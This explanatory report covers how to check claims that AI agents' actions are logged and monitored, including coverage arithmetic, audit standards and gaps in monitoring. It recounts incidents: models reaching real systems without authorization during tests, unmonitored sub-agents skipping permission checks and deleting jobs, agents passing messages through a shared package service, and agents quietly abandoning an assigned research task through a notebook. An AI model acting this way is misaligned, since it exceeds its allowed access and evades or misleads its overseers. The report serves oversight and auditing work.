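# Verifying claims that an AI agent's actions are logged and monitored

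## What does a logging and monitoring claim assert?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools such as a command shell, a web browser, an email account or a company database. Firms use agents to write and run software, handle documents and send messages, often with nobody watching. Because agents can take actions such as deleting files or sending emails, the companies that build and run them often say that they log what the agents do and monitor those logs. A log is a stored record of events. A monitor is a program, often a second language model, that checks these records and flags suspicious ones.

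Governments have begun to ask for both logging and monitoring. In May 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) and five partner agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK released joint guidance on adopting agents. According to TechInformed, the agencies tell operators to monitor all agent operations, including tool calls, internal reasoning and actions, not just inputs and outputs. In the European Union, Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow automatic recording of events. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) points out that this duty applies from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, and that Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a given claim.

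### The path of one tool call

A language model only produces output; other software has to turn that output into an effect. *How tool use works*, a guide for programmers from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, explains that the model emits a structured request naming a tool and its arguments, a separate program runs the operation, and the result goes back into the conversation. The software that runs the model and passes on its tool calls is called the harness.

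*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) follows one such call through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file. The harness sends the model its instructions, a list of available tools and the request. The model replies with a shell tool call that contains an ID, a command that prints the file, and the folder in which to run the command. The harness runs the command, appends the output to the conversation under the same ID, and sends the whole conversation back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model produces a message for the user instead of another call.

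The harness stores that conversation as a transcript. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, audited sixteen agent frameworks and found that only the harness wrote the record in every one. They also found records with unmarked gaps. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts one tool call per turn. When a model sent three in one reply, the harness rejected the reply, asked for a single call, and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. With one vendor's model, rejected replies were missing from the records of 19 of 28 runs. The harness never executed the rejected calls, so the gaps hid attempts but not effects, though each record still looked complete.

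Once the harness runs a command, the operating system starts a process, which can open files, start further processes and connect to other machines. The operating system, or security software installed on it, can write these events to a host log. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compares system-level records with those made inside the application, using an agent that a malicious web page has misled into planting a backdoor. The application's record shows a successful call to run a script but omits the processes that the script goes on to start. At system level, the record shows a shell process writing to a file. Because it doesn't include the instruction behind that action, a harmless script and a malicious one can look alike. The AgentSight tool joins the two records by tracking which process started which, by timing, and by matching file names and commands in the model's replies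 against what the system then ran. It slowed three test tasks by 2.9% on average, which suggests that performance overhead is not the main obstacle, though three tasks on one server are a small sample.

If the process contacts another machine, a firewall or proxy between them can log the address, the time and the amount of data. It usually cannot record the content of encrypted traffic unless the operator has arranged to decrypt it. The receiving service writes its own log of what arrived. Zhao and his co-authors give an invented teaching example in which an email leaves three such records. At 10:02:11 an authorization server, the system that issues permissions, logs a person's approval of one recipient and one attachment. At 10:02:14 the agent's log records the email being sent. At 10:02:15 the mail gateway logs the delivery, with a fingerprint of the attachment that the gateway computed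 itself. Agreement among the three is much stronger evidence than any one of them, because the agent and the team that runs it write only the second.

Who writes the log also depends on the tool. Anthropic runs some tools, such as web search, on its own servers. One customer request may trigger several searches there, and the customer's transcript of those searches contains whatever Anthropic returned. Codex users can add tools through MCP servers, which are separate programs that communicate over a shared protocol, and Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox does not cover them. The harness can store the request to an MCP server and the reply, but what the server did in between will appear only in records kept elsewhere. A claim about "all actions" therefore covers several logs with different owners.

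### From an action to a response

Logging records events, and monitoring examines those records. A firm can log every action without examining any of them, and a monitor cannot flag an event that no log contains. Conventional computer security treats the two as one area of weakness and has found it awkward to check. OWASP's *A09:2021* (2021), an entry in a well-known ranking of software security risks, notes that testing often relies on interviews or on asking whether anyone noticed the attacks in a penetration test. MITRE's *OWASP Top Ten 2025 Category A09:2025* uses the category's newer name, "Logging & Alerting Failures", which emphasizes whether a warning goes out.

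The sentence "all actions are logged and monitored" contains at least four assertions, and a reader reassured by it usually assumes two more, both about people.

| Link | What has to be true | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | Some system writes down the action in enough detail to reconstruct it | Comparison with a record that neither the agent nor its team controls |
| Survival | The record stays as written until someone needs it | Write and delete permissions, retention settings, fingerprints of the log held by another party |
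| Examination | A monitor processes the record | The monitor's own run history, counted against the log |
| Flagging | The monitor flags the action if it is harmful | Trials with actions already known to be harmful |
| Reading | A person opens the flag and looks at the case | Case files with names and times |
| Response | Someone acts while action can still prevent or limit the harm | Time from action to response, in real cases or drills |

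Evidence for one link does not establish the next. For example, OpenAI's statement that it monitors 99.9% of its internal coding traffic covers examination, but not how much harm the monitor recognizes. A claim about a single link can also be true but incomplete. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a log that notes a database call but omits the query and the data returned. The action counts as recorded, but the entry doesn't show whether the agent fetched one customer's address or the whole table.

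Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) gives figures for several links. For more than 90% of Anthropic's employees, a supervising model runs on at least 10% of the code edits and shell commands generated by Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The share of actions examined is higher than 10% because the supervisor also analyzes the other actions in the same session. It produces roughly 10,000 positives a week. A second model removes common false alarms, a third step summarizes what remains, and a researcher reviews the summaries along with about 20 transcripts a week. Anthropic reports that the supervisor caught 91% of 187 synthetic sessions containing subtle attacks, and between 98% and 100% in three smaller sets. It did not run this evaluation on the second model, so the 91% applies only to the supervisor, and the number of true positives the second model discards is unknown.

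For the response link, timing matters as much as diligence. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that OpenAI's monitor for internal coding agents checks actions after the fact, and that a faster version could eventually check them beforehand. Over five months, about 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them from deliberate internal tests, and went to OpenAI's safety oversight and security incident teams. A late check is still useful against a slow-moving problem, such as a flaw planted in unreleased code, but it cannot recall an email the agent has already sent.

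### The arithmetic of the chain

Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that agents take 1,000 harmful actions. Logs capture 95% of them. A monitor scans 90% of the captured ones, flags 80% of those it scans, and people read 70% of those flags. The share that a person sees is

0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.70 ≈ 0.48,

or about 479 of the 1,000. Each of the four figures would look respectable in a report. Missing records account for 50 of the losses, unscanned records for 95, the monitor's misses for 171 and unread flags for 205. The example also assumes that every record survives intact, and it stops at reading. If people then act in time on half of what they read, the chain stops or limits about 24% of the harm.

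The product can never exceed its smallest factor, so improving a link that is already strong raises the product only a little. Perfect recording would raise it from 48% to 50%, while reading 90% of the flags would raise it to 62%.

The multiplication is valid only if each rate is conditional on the links before it. The 80% has to be the share flagged among harmful actions that the logs captured and the monitor scanned. A developer normally measures something else, such as the share flagged in a prepared test set, and the two shares match only if real harmful sessions resemble the prepared ones. Anthropic's 91% has this limitation because it comes from synthetic sessions.

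Every rate must also hold for harmful actions in particular, which is harder because operators mostly count ordinary traffic. In another invented case, 99% of the actions a firm records come from its standard coding tool, and the monitor scans them all. The other 1% come from scripts that engineers run on their own machines, which the monitor doesn't scan. The firm can truthfully report that it scans 99% of recorded actions. But if 60 of every 100 recorded harmful actions come from the scripts, the monitor scans only 40% of recorded harmful actions. Using that rate in the chain lowers the share of harmful actions a person sees from 48% to about 21%.

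There are three reasons to expect this clustering. A new or improvised setup often lacks monitoring because nobody has connected it yet, and it may lack other restrictions for the same reason. An agent pursuing a harmful aim may also favour routes with less oversight. And operators sometimes leave a group out for a reason related to the risk. For example, Anthropic's figure excludes a fairly small minority of employees who opted out. Their sessions are not a random sample, since some opted out because they use Claude Code with user data that requires privacy protections the monitor cannot yet provide.

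The per-action figure can also understate the chance of detecting a harmful episode. An episode often consists of many actions, and flagging one may be enough to expose the whole session, especially if the monitor reads all of it. But additional actions improve the odds of detection only to the extent that the chances of catching each one are independent. For example, if an agent takes twenty harmful actions on a machine with no logging, the monitor sees none of them.

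### Who makes the claim, and who checks it

Developers make logging and monitoring claims in risk reports and in system cards, the documents they publish alongside a new model. Firms that deploy agents also make these claims, and Zhao lists system documentation, procurement answers and incident reports as the usual places. The two groups' claims often cover different systems. A developer's risk report may concern agents working inside its own company, while a deploying firm usually describes a product that handles its clients' data. The deploying firm may also depend on the model's provider for part of the record.

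Reviewers differ mainly in what they can access. An internal safety or security team can open the raw logs, but it works for the organization that made the claim and may run the logging itself. Outside evaluators and auditors are more independent, but they depend on the access they negotiate. Customers generally see the least of the vendor's systems, and Zhao advises them to ask who writes each record and whether they, or an auditor they appoint, can obtain it. However, the agent often acts on systems that customers own, and the vendor doesn't control the logs of those systems.

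All of them need an answer because safety arguments depend on the claim. A developer can argue that its model has no harmful aims, that it lacks the ability to do serious damage, or that people would catch it. Anthropic's report combines these arguments when it assesses sabotage, in which a model uses its access within an organization to tamper with systems or decisions in ways that make a later catastrophe more likely. It says that where models do significant technical work with little human oversight, the likelihood would depend on how far they had dangerous goals and how far they were monitored. It lists internal monitoring among the mitigations in place and rates the risk "very low but not negligible".

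The report adds that neither the supervising models nor employees found any action in real use that would contribute significantly to the sabotage routes it considers. The chain determines how reassuring such a finding is. At the invented rates above, if an agent took one harmful action, there would be a 52% chance that no person saw it through monitoring. The chance would be 79% if harmful actions were clustered in the unscanned scripts.

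## How must the claim be worded before it can be tested?

A coverage rate is useful to a reviewer only if it is clear what the rate counts. The sentence "all actions are logged and monitored" names no period, no list of systems and no record that could prove it wrong. Zhao and his co-authors call a claim about an agent auditable when it specifies four things:

- the policy that the actions had to meet, and its version
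- the actions and the period covered
- the records needed to settle the claim, which the reviewer must be able to obtain, and who writes each of them
- the decision rule, which fixes what evidence leads to which verdict

The operator and the reviewer have to settle all four before reaching a verdict. Otherwise, the operator could find an awkward email and decide afterwards that the policy never applied to it. The version matters because a firm may change its policy during the period. The writers matter because a record is only as reliable as the people and systems able to write or change it.

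The definition comes from financial and assurance auditing. ISAE 3000, an international standard for checking statements other than financial accounts, requires practitioners to ask, before accepting a job, whether the criteria are suitable and the evidence is obtainable. Zhao borrows that structure but leaves out materiality (how large an error must be before it matters), sampling and the auditor's independence. Those omissions matter little for a claim about "every" action, but a claim about 99.9% of actions allows some errors, so it needs a rule for counting them.

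In Zhao's teaching example, a firm says on its website that "a person approves every external email" its agent sends. The auditable version covers only emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026. Each email must fall within a grant, which is a permission issued by the firm's authorization server. The grant must name the recipient and the attachment, and a signed-in person must have approved it beforehand. This version omits emails without attachments and lets one approval cover a batch of documents, so a reviewer who confirms it hasn't confirmed the claim on the website.

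### Supported, contradicted or undecidable

A claim that every action met a policy is contradicted if the records establish that one authenticated action within the claim's scope broke the policy. In the example, the agent emails a press address after a user clicks "confirm" in the chat window. The mail gateway recorded the delivery, but the authorization server's log contains no matching grant. That email is enough to contradict the claim, provided the server's log is complete for the period in which someone could have issued the grant. The log must be complete because the violation is the absence of a grant. For another email in the example, the server had lost an hour of its log during a storage migration, and that hour might have recorded the grant. Zhao's verdict on that email is undecidable, with the lost log reported as a separate record-keeping failure.

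Supporting the claim requires much more evidence, which must show that the records captured every action in scope and that each action met the policy. The agent's own log can't show that every action was captured, because a log with an omitted action looks the same as a complete one. Any claim that is neither supported nor refuted is undecidable, and the reviewer must then name the record that would have settled it. A screenshot of a settings page with logging switched on leaves the claim undecidable, because a configuration shows what a system could record but not what it actually recorded.

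Zhao constructed the emails for teaching and did not test whether reviewers who use the method reach correct verdicts. The chapter suggests testing this by planting known violations in a complete set of records, deleting some of the records, and counting how often reviewers give the correct answer, including "undecidable" where that is correct. Until someone runs this test, the case for the method rests on its logic and on the older auditing practice behind it.

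### OpenAI's 99.9%

In March 2026 OpenAI published "How we monitor internal coding agents for misalignment", where misalignment means behavior that departs from what the people in charge intended. OpenAI said it monitored 99.9% of its internal coding traffic with its most powerful models. The monitor, which at the time was GPT-5.4 Thinking, received the agent's full conversation, including what the agent had read, its tool calls and its chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it acts). OpenAI said more severe cases went to human review within 30 minutes.

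This covers much of each session but is limited to the transcript, so it omits whatever a program does after a tool call starts it.

OpenAI also disclosed that less than 0.1% of traffic, mostly from bespoke or local setups, was outside the monitoring, and that it was working to close the gap. A bespoke setup might be a harness that a team built for one project, and a local one might be a script on an engineer's own machine. A reviewer can use this disclosure to decide where to look first, but the unmonitored traffic could carry more than 0.1% of the risk.

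The phrase "internal coding traffic" creates a larger exclusion by limiting the total used to calculate the percentage. "Internal" leaves out the agents that OpenAI's customers run. "Coding" leaves out agents that employees use for other work, such as browsing or handling documents, and it is unclear how the company would classify an agent that writes code to run an experiment. Research workloads were outside the monitoring. The missing 0.1% includes none of this traffic because the total excludes it.

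### How the unit changes the percentage

"Traffic" could mean sessions, requests, tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) or actions. The choice can greatly change the result. The table below shows invented data for one week at a company that runs agents on four surfaces.

| Surface | Monitored? | Sessions | Actions | Tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard coding tool | Yes | 90,000 | 1,800,000 | 4,500 |
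| Code-review bot | Yes | 9,900 | 99,000 | 400 |
| Local scripts | No | 80 | 40,000 | 60 |
| Custom long-running harness | No | 20 | 160,000 | 240 |
| **Share monitored** | | **99.9%** | **90.5%** | **94.2%** |

Counted by surface, the company monitors two out of four, or 50%. All four percentages are correct descriptions of the same week.

They differ because the 100 unmonitored sessions are much longer than the others. Suppose a share *u* of sessions goes unmonitored, and those sessions contain on average *k* times as many actions as the monitored ones. The share of actions monitored is then

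(1 − u) / (1 − u + uk).

If *u* is 0.1%, coverage by action is 99.0% when unmonitored sessions are ten times as long as monitored ones, 90.9% when they are a hundred times as long, and 50.0% when they are a thousand times as long. Such differences are plausible where one session is a quick question in a code editor and another is a job that runs unattended for days. Coverage by session can also understate coverage by action, which is above 99.9% if the unmonitored sessions are mostly brief tests.

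Each unit has its own distortion. Counting sessions gives a one-minute request the same weight as a week of work. Counting tokens gives extra weight to reading, so an agent that loads a large file adds far more to the total than one that deletes a database with a short command. Counting surfaces gives a rarely used script the same weight as the main product, though it reveals gaps that the other units hide.

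Actions are closest to what a safety argument needs, but someone has to define them. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) broadly counts any request made through a model that causes a system outside it to read, write, compute, transmit or otherwise act on information. This includes low-risk reads, which might make up most of the total and could make coverage look good even if the monitor missed many of the emails and deletions. The definition also counts only the initial request, so a command that starts fifty processes is one invocation. A company can avoid much of this trouble by publishing counts for each surface, with reads separate from actions that change something. Readers can then calculate the share that matters to them.

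### The statement rewritten

Zhao's worksheet can serve as a model for turning OpenAI's statement into a testable claim. The right-hand column below is illustrative and does not describe OpenAI's actual records or procedures.

| Part of the claim | OpenAI's statement | A testable version |
|---|---|---|
| Policy and version | "Monitors" for signs of misalignment | Monitoring policy, version 1: a named model with a fixed prompt processes the whole transcript and stores a result within 24 hours of the session's end |
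| Actions | Internal coding traffic | Every tool call that an OpenAI model requests in a session started by an employee or an internal job, where the agent can read or change code, on any surface |
| Period | "Now" | 1–31 March 2026 |
| Share | 99.9% | Tool calls with a stored monitor result, divided by all tool calls in scope, in total and for each surface |
| Records and writers | None named | Request log of the model servers (infrastructure team); the monitor's run log (monitoring team); list of accounts with access to the models (identity team) |
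| Decision rule | None stated | Supported if the request log accounts for every tool call in scope and at least 99.9% have a result; contradicted if more than 0.1% demonstrably have none; otherwise undecidable |
| Out of reach | Not addressed | Whether the monitor recognizes misalignment; what a process does after a tool call starts it |

The first line defines the numerator. Without it, a session could count as monitored even if the monitor crashed halfway through or received only the last few messages. The period matters because a monthly average can hide an outage. If traffic is steady, a complete monitor outage of about 45 minutes uses up the whole 0.1% for a 31-day month, even if every surface is connected to the monitor. A reviewer should ask for the longest interruption as well as the average.

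The decision rule needs more care than it does for a claim about every action, because one exception no longer disproves the claim. Let *M* be the number of monitored actions and *U* the number of unmonitored ones. Coverage is M / (M + U), which is at least 99.9% only if *U* is no larger than M / 999. In the invented week above, the monitor processed 1,899,000 actions, so the claim allows up to 1,900 unmonitored ones. A reviewer who can authenticate 1,901 has contradicted it. Finding only 150 doesn't support the claim, because the reviewer also needs an upper limit on how many others remain unfound. The reviewer can get *M* from the monitor's run log but needs another record for *U*.

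OpenAI may be better placed than most firms to supply that record. Its agents normally have to send requests to servers that the company controls, whether they run in the standard tool or in someone's local script. A request log from those servers could provide a total that includes setups nobody had connected to the monitor. A team other than the one whose coverage is under review would have to supply the log, and the total would include some tool calls that the harness later rejected. Someone outside the company who has only the published statement can't calculate either number, so they can't test the rewritten claim, but that isn't evidence that the claim is false.

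### What audit rules and standards offer

Financial auditors separate two properties that people often confuse when they say actions are "logged". As Zhao explains, the international auditing standard ISA 315 distinguishes occurrence, meaning that recorded events happened, from completeness, meaning that the record includes every event that happened. To test occurrence, a reviewer picks entries from the agent's log and looks for each in an outside record, such as the mail gateway's. To test completeness, the reviewer starts with the gateway's deliveries and looks for each in the agent's log. If the agent's log contains only half of the emails, every entry can still pass the occurrence test.

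An incomplete log also inflates the coverage percentage, because the total leaves out the missing actions. If a log misses 5% of actions and a monitor processes 99.9% of the logged actions, the monitor covers 94.9% of all actions.

For logging itself, a common reference is a catalogue of security controls from NIST, the US standards agency. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), usually known as SP 800-53, describes its controls as "flexible and customizable". The audit controls show what this means in practice. FedRAMP's *Audit and Accountability (AU)* reproduces the official text from a catalogue last modified in May 2026. (FedRAMP is the program that authorizes cloud services for use by US federal agencies.)

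Control AU-2 requires an organization to identify the types of event its system can log, select which of them to log, and explain why that selection is adequate for investigating incidents. AU-12 requires the system to generate records for the selected types, and AU-3 requires each record to show what happened, when and where it happened, its source and outcome, and who was involved. AU-6 requires someone to review the records for inappropriate or unusual activity. AU-9 requires the records to be protected from unauthorized access, modification and deletion. The controls contain blanks marked "organization-defined", so the organization chooses which events to log, how often to review the records and what counts as unusual.

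AU-5 deals with logging failures, which matter for any claim about a whole period. The organization must alert designated people within a time it sets and take any further steps it has specified. According to the guidance that Open Security Architecture reproduces, an organization may decide to do nothing beyond the alert, so an agent could keep working while the log is down. A stricter option in the catalogue shuts down or restricts the system when logging fails, unless an alternative log exists. FedRAMP does not include that option in its baselines, which are the sets of controls it expects from providers.

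On 16 October 2026, NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for incidents that arise while organizations train or evaluate highly capable agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that the agencies recommend strictly limiting agents' network access and routing permitted connections through a monitored gateway. Such a gateway could also give a reviewer a second record of what agents sent. The practices go further than AU-5 on outages. They call for shutdown policies that cover monitor outages and tampering, and for checks that monitoring and logging work before agents restart, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI.

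NIST is also adapting its older guidance. It is writing "overlays" that tailor SP 800-53, its catalogue of security and privacy controls, to particular kinds of system, and the project's use cases include single-agent and multi-agent systems. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the agency will examine how logging and monitoring should change for AI, which could lead to an update of its log-management guide, SP 800-92.

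The logging duty in Article 12 of the EU AI Act applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. An amending regulation of July 2026 set these dates. Whether an agent counts as high-risk depends on its use or on the product that contains it, so the duty may not apply to a coding agent that a developer runs internally.

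Two technical standards are meant to add detail to Article 12, and neither was final when Smith (2026) reviewed them in June in *Two standards, one architecture*. ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, sets out common capabilities, requirements and an information model for recording events in AI systems. It had reached the final-draft stage, and Zhao found it still at that stage in September. The European counterpart, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1*, went to national standards bodies for comment in May 2026. Its catalogue entry gives a publication date of 30 May 2027, about six months before the first Article 12 duties apply. The entry also lists the standard as not harmonized with the AI Act, so following it does not yet bring a legal presumption of compliance.

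The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, is working on agent identity and permissions. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) proposed building these on existing standards. An IETF working group adopted the draft and by September 2026 had replaced it with one called AI Identity Management System (AIMS). The new draft is still in progress and creates no legal duty.

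The IETF's *AI-Auth* (July 2026) would require tamper-evident audit records, in which later changes can be detected. The minimum contents include the agent's identity, the person or system it acts for, the tool, the action requested, the authorization decision and the time. Zhao points out that the minimum fields in AIMS omit the arguments that determine an action's effect. A log could therefore meet the minimum by recording that an agent asked to send an email, even if it omitted the recipient.

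### Does compliance prove coverage?

A firm might tell a reviewer that it already meets one of these rules, and perhaps that an outside assessor has confirmed it. Compliance can show that a logging system exists, that someone is supposed to receive an alert when it fails, and that the firm has thought about which events to record. Otherwise, the reviewer would have to establish all of that separately.

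A firm can meet its logging requirements under AU-2 without logging every action. Suppose it chooses logins, permission changes and file deletions as its event types, and its assessor accepts the rationale. If an agent then emails a client list to the wrong address, the email isn't logged. The firm has done what its chosen settings require, but its public claim that it logs every agent action is false. Article 12 leaves a similar gap. It requires only that a system allow recording and, as Zhao notes, doesn't specify which records or which writers would settle a particular claim. The IETF's July text explicitly leaves both the policy and the criteria for compliance to each deployment.

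A firm could fill in the blanks far more strictly, by selecting every tool call on every surface for logging and requiring agents to stop when logging fails. Compliance would then be much stronger evidence, though the reviewer would still need an outside record to check that the log is complete. A certificate shows only that the firm met its own settings, so the most useful documents to request are the settings for each control and the written rationale that AU-2 requires.

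FedRAMP fills in one relevant blank itself. For AU-12, it requires coverage of at least all system and network components "where audit capability is deployed/available". A component without that capability falls outside this minimum, even if agents run on it.

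## Which agent actions go unrecorded or unwatched?

Agent actions can go missing from the record in components without audit capability, which FedRAMP's minimum leaves out, and in other places too. Most gaps come from ordinary engineering and don't require an agent that is trying to hide its actions. For example, an engineer may write a quick script that bypasses the standard tool, or a storage system may delete old files on schedule.

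If an action was recorded but nobody watched it, someone can still examine the record months later. Without a record, the firm may never learn what the agent did. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, which covers the period to 15 July, disclosed one failure to record actions and one failure to monitor recorded actions.

Gaps also weaken a safety argument in the same report. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), a LessWrong commentary, summarizes the argument that a model that takes harmful actions will probably try more than once, many of its attempts will fall on a monitored surface (a route by which people run agents), and Anthropic will detect at least one and respond. Suppose monitored surfaces carry 80% of agent use. If five attempts fall on surfaces independently, the chance that at least one is monitored is 1 − 0.2⁵, or 99.97%. If all five come from the same job, and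 so run on the same surface, the chance is only 80%. The argument is therefore stronger for a bad tendency that appears across many tasks than for one agent working on one unmonitored surface.

### Surfaces nobody connected

Engineers often attach a monitor at a single point, such as the harness of the company's standard coding tool, so it does not cover agents that run through other software. A researcher's local script may call the model directly, and contractors may use a separate website. Testers write their own software for evaluations, some of which run at other companies. Agents also act during training, when a model can practise tasks with working tools and receive a score for each attempt. The training team may think of the resulting transcripts as data rather than as a record of actions that someone should check.

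Anthropic's monitoring had a gap in its coverage of evaluations. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) discusses three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests. The tests ran in an outside company's environment, where someone had left internet access open by mistake. Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but it generally only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

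The earliest incident took place in April 2026 and went undetected for about three months, according to a letter to Anthropic from the office of US Rep. Casar. Anthropic began reviewing its evaluation transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. McKerchar's *When AI doesn't know the target is real* says the review covered 141,006 runs in which a model could conceivably have reached the internet. Anthropic already had the evidence it needed to find the incidents, but it took OpenAI's disclosure to prompt a search.

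To look for these gaps, a reviewer can ask for a list of every account and access key that can call the model, with its owner, its harness and the date of its latest monitor result. Any entry without a monitor result needs an explanation. For evaluations at other companies, the reviewer also needs to know who keeps the transcripts and who examines them.

### Eleven months of contractor chats

Anthropic uses blocking classifiers, models that screen conversations and stop those that could help someone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that from May 2025 to April 2026 these classifiers did not cover the company's human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to Claude and rate its answers. Roughly 50,000 people had access to the platforms and produced around 133 million exchanges. These were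 chats, not agent actions, but a monitor for agents could also leave whole platforms uncovered.

The cause was a flag meant only for internal use, which switched off the blocking and also stopped the system from recording what the classifiers would have flagged. The record of classifier flags would have contained nothing from these platforms whether or not anyone had misused them.

Anthropic had kept the raw transcripts, so it could still run Claude Sonnet 5 over every message people had sent during the period, with instructions to flag harmful biological content. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and all but 62 of the rest came from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke harmful answers. Staff then read those 62 and a random sample of 30 from the red-teaming exercises. None contained clearly worrying misuse,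 but a few could have served harmful as well as legitimate purposes. This is fairly reassuring, but it depends on Sonnet 5 having recognized the dangerous conversations among millions of harmless ones.

The gap closed in April 2026. In the same month, an outside tip alerted Anthropic to contractors who had obtained an access key through a flaw in a data collection platform. Neither The Next Web nor another detailed account, rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), explains how Anthropic discovered the gap or connects that discovery to the tip. Anthropic later raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low".

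### Why an inventory cannot reveal an unknown surface

Anthropic's previous risk report, published in February while the contractor gap was open, did not treat the human feedback platforms as a source of risk. Someone who carefully checked every surface in the report would therefore still have missed them.

The same problem affects any list that a firm compiles from what it already knows. Suppose a firm lists 20 surfaces and proves that its monitor covers each one. If the monitor misses five other surfaces that nobody listed, true coverage is 20 out of 25, or 80%. The firm still calculates its coverage by surface as 100%, because it counts only the surfaces on its list. Checking the 20 more thoroughly can't reveal the other five, because every check starts from the list.

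The omissions are unlikely to be random. Firms usually build an inventory by asking teams what they run, and a team that forgot to connect a script to the monitor may well forget to report the script too. Some employees also prefer not to ask permission to use agents. Anthropic's *Zero risk isn't the job*, a guide for corporate security chiefs, warns that refusing requests to use agents leads employees to adopt them anyway, with no monitoring data and usually no way to switch them off.

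To find an unknown surface, a reviewer needs a record that the surface creates simply by operating, such as the model servers' request log or the bill for computing time. Neither record covers everything. If an engineer downloads a model and runs it on a personal machine, the company's request log will not show it. Anthropic took the contractor case as evidence of an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

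### Log entries that leave out the effect

Even on a monitored surface, an action can appear in the log without important details. In the backdoor example from Zheng and colleagues, the application's record showed a command to run a script but not the programs that the script started. An entry for an email may include the subject but not the recipient. A harness may also shorten a long output before storing it, so the log contains only the first page of a file that the agent's command returned in full.

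These omissions are usually reasonable at the time. Developers design most logs for fixing software, so they keep what helps explain a crash and drop what takes up space. A safety reviewer needs to know who received the data and what changed, details that developers often don't need when looking for a bug.

Missing context can also make a rule impossible to check. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a study that ran existing agent records through a program that checks rules about the order of events. The records rarely included approvals and never included timestamps, so the program couldn't determine whether an agent had approval before it acted. It could only flag generally risky types of action.

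A reviewer can find many gaps in the logs by asking for one real log entry for each tool and trying to work out, from the entry alone, what the action changed and whom it affected. If the tool can start other programs, the reviewer should also request the operating system's record for the same minutes. It also helps to know the length limit for stored outputs and whether the harness marks where it cut the text.

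### Sub-agents and jobs that outlive the session

An agent may start sub-agents and give each one part of a large task. Each sub-agent has its own context (the text it works from) and may have its own transcript. The parent's transcript may contain only the instructions the parent gave and the summaries it received. If the harness stores only the parent's transcript, the record omits the sub-agents' actions but still looks complete.

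Actions can also go unwatched because of when a monitor reads the record. An agent can submit a job to a computing cluster, end its session and leave the job running for days. A monitor that reads each transcript when the session closes will see the submission but not the results. Some agents' sessions have no natural end. *Agents of Chaos*, a set of case studies, covers agents that operate as long-running services, each with its own machine and persistent storage. The operator of such an agent has to decide when a monitor should read the record, since the session may never finish.

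Section 5.2.5 of Anthropic's August report describes a failure involving sub-agents. As rud.is recounts it, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic did not log this employee's AI use or cover it with automated offline monitoring, which examines records after the fact. Outdated instructions caused the agent to start sub-agents with permission checks switched off. The sub-agents were also unmonitored, and one deleted a large number of jobs.

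Anthropic found out because jobs were missing. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, which is plausible, but it can't confirm this without a record of what the agent was doing. Anthropic could reconstruct the contractor failure from stored transcripts, even though that failure involved far more people and lasted far longer. Detecting the deletions is weak evidence that Anthropic would notice other cases, because deleting many jobs causes disruption that people notice, while reading a sensitive file would not.

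Neither rud.is nor *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) gives the number of agents or jobs, or how long the agents ran. Anthropic has since added blocking controls that it thinks would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping permission checks. When Anthropic published its risk report, its offline monitoring still did not cover all employees or all use of the sensitive clusters.

A reviewer can test for this gap by choosing a few parent sessions and requesting the full transcript of every sub-agent they started. For each sub-agent, the records should identify its parent, the person responsible and the permissions it received. The reviewer should also ask which jobs were still running when each session closed, and which log covers them. The reviewer should especially check whether sub-agents are monitored by default or only if someone remembers to turn monitoring on.

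### Side channels

A side channel here is a shared service, such as a folder, database or code repository, through which agents can pass data without any tool call that looks like communication. One agent writes to it and another reads from it later. The logs may contain both actions, but as an ordinary write and an ordinary read in different sessions.

Agents can send each other messages through resources that engineers have them share for practical reasons. Agents on the same project need common files, and a shared store of software packages avoids repeated downloads. In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, OpenAI's agents used a shared package service as a message board.

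People can miss messages even when they aren't hidden. The blog post *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026) retells another case from the August report, in which several Claude agents shared a notebook while working on an alignment experiment. Their task was to find training data that looks harmless to monitors but makes a model misbehave. One agent was uncomfortable with this. It decided to refine known methods and stop looking for new ones, and wrote this in the notebook, where other agents read it and did the same. The researchers mostly followed automated scores, which still looked normal. After three days, someone noticed that progress was slow and opened the notebook.

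The agents wrote their reasons in plain language in a notebook that the researchers could open at any time. Nobody watched the notebook, but it was recorded, so the researchers could reconstruct what had happened. This would have been much harder if the agents had influenced each other through a service that kept no history.

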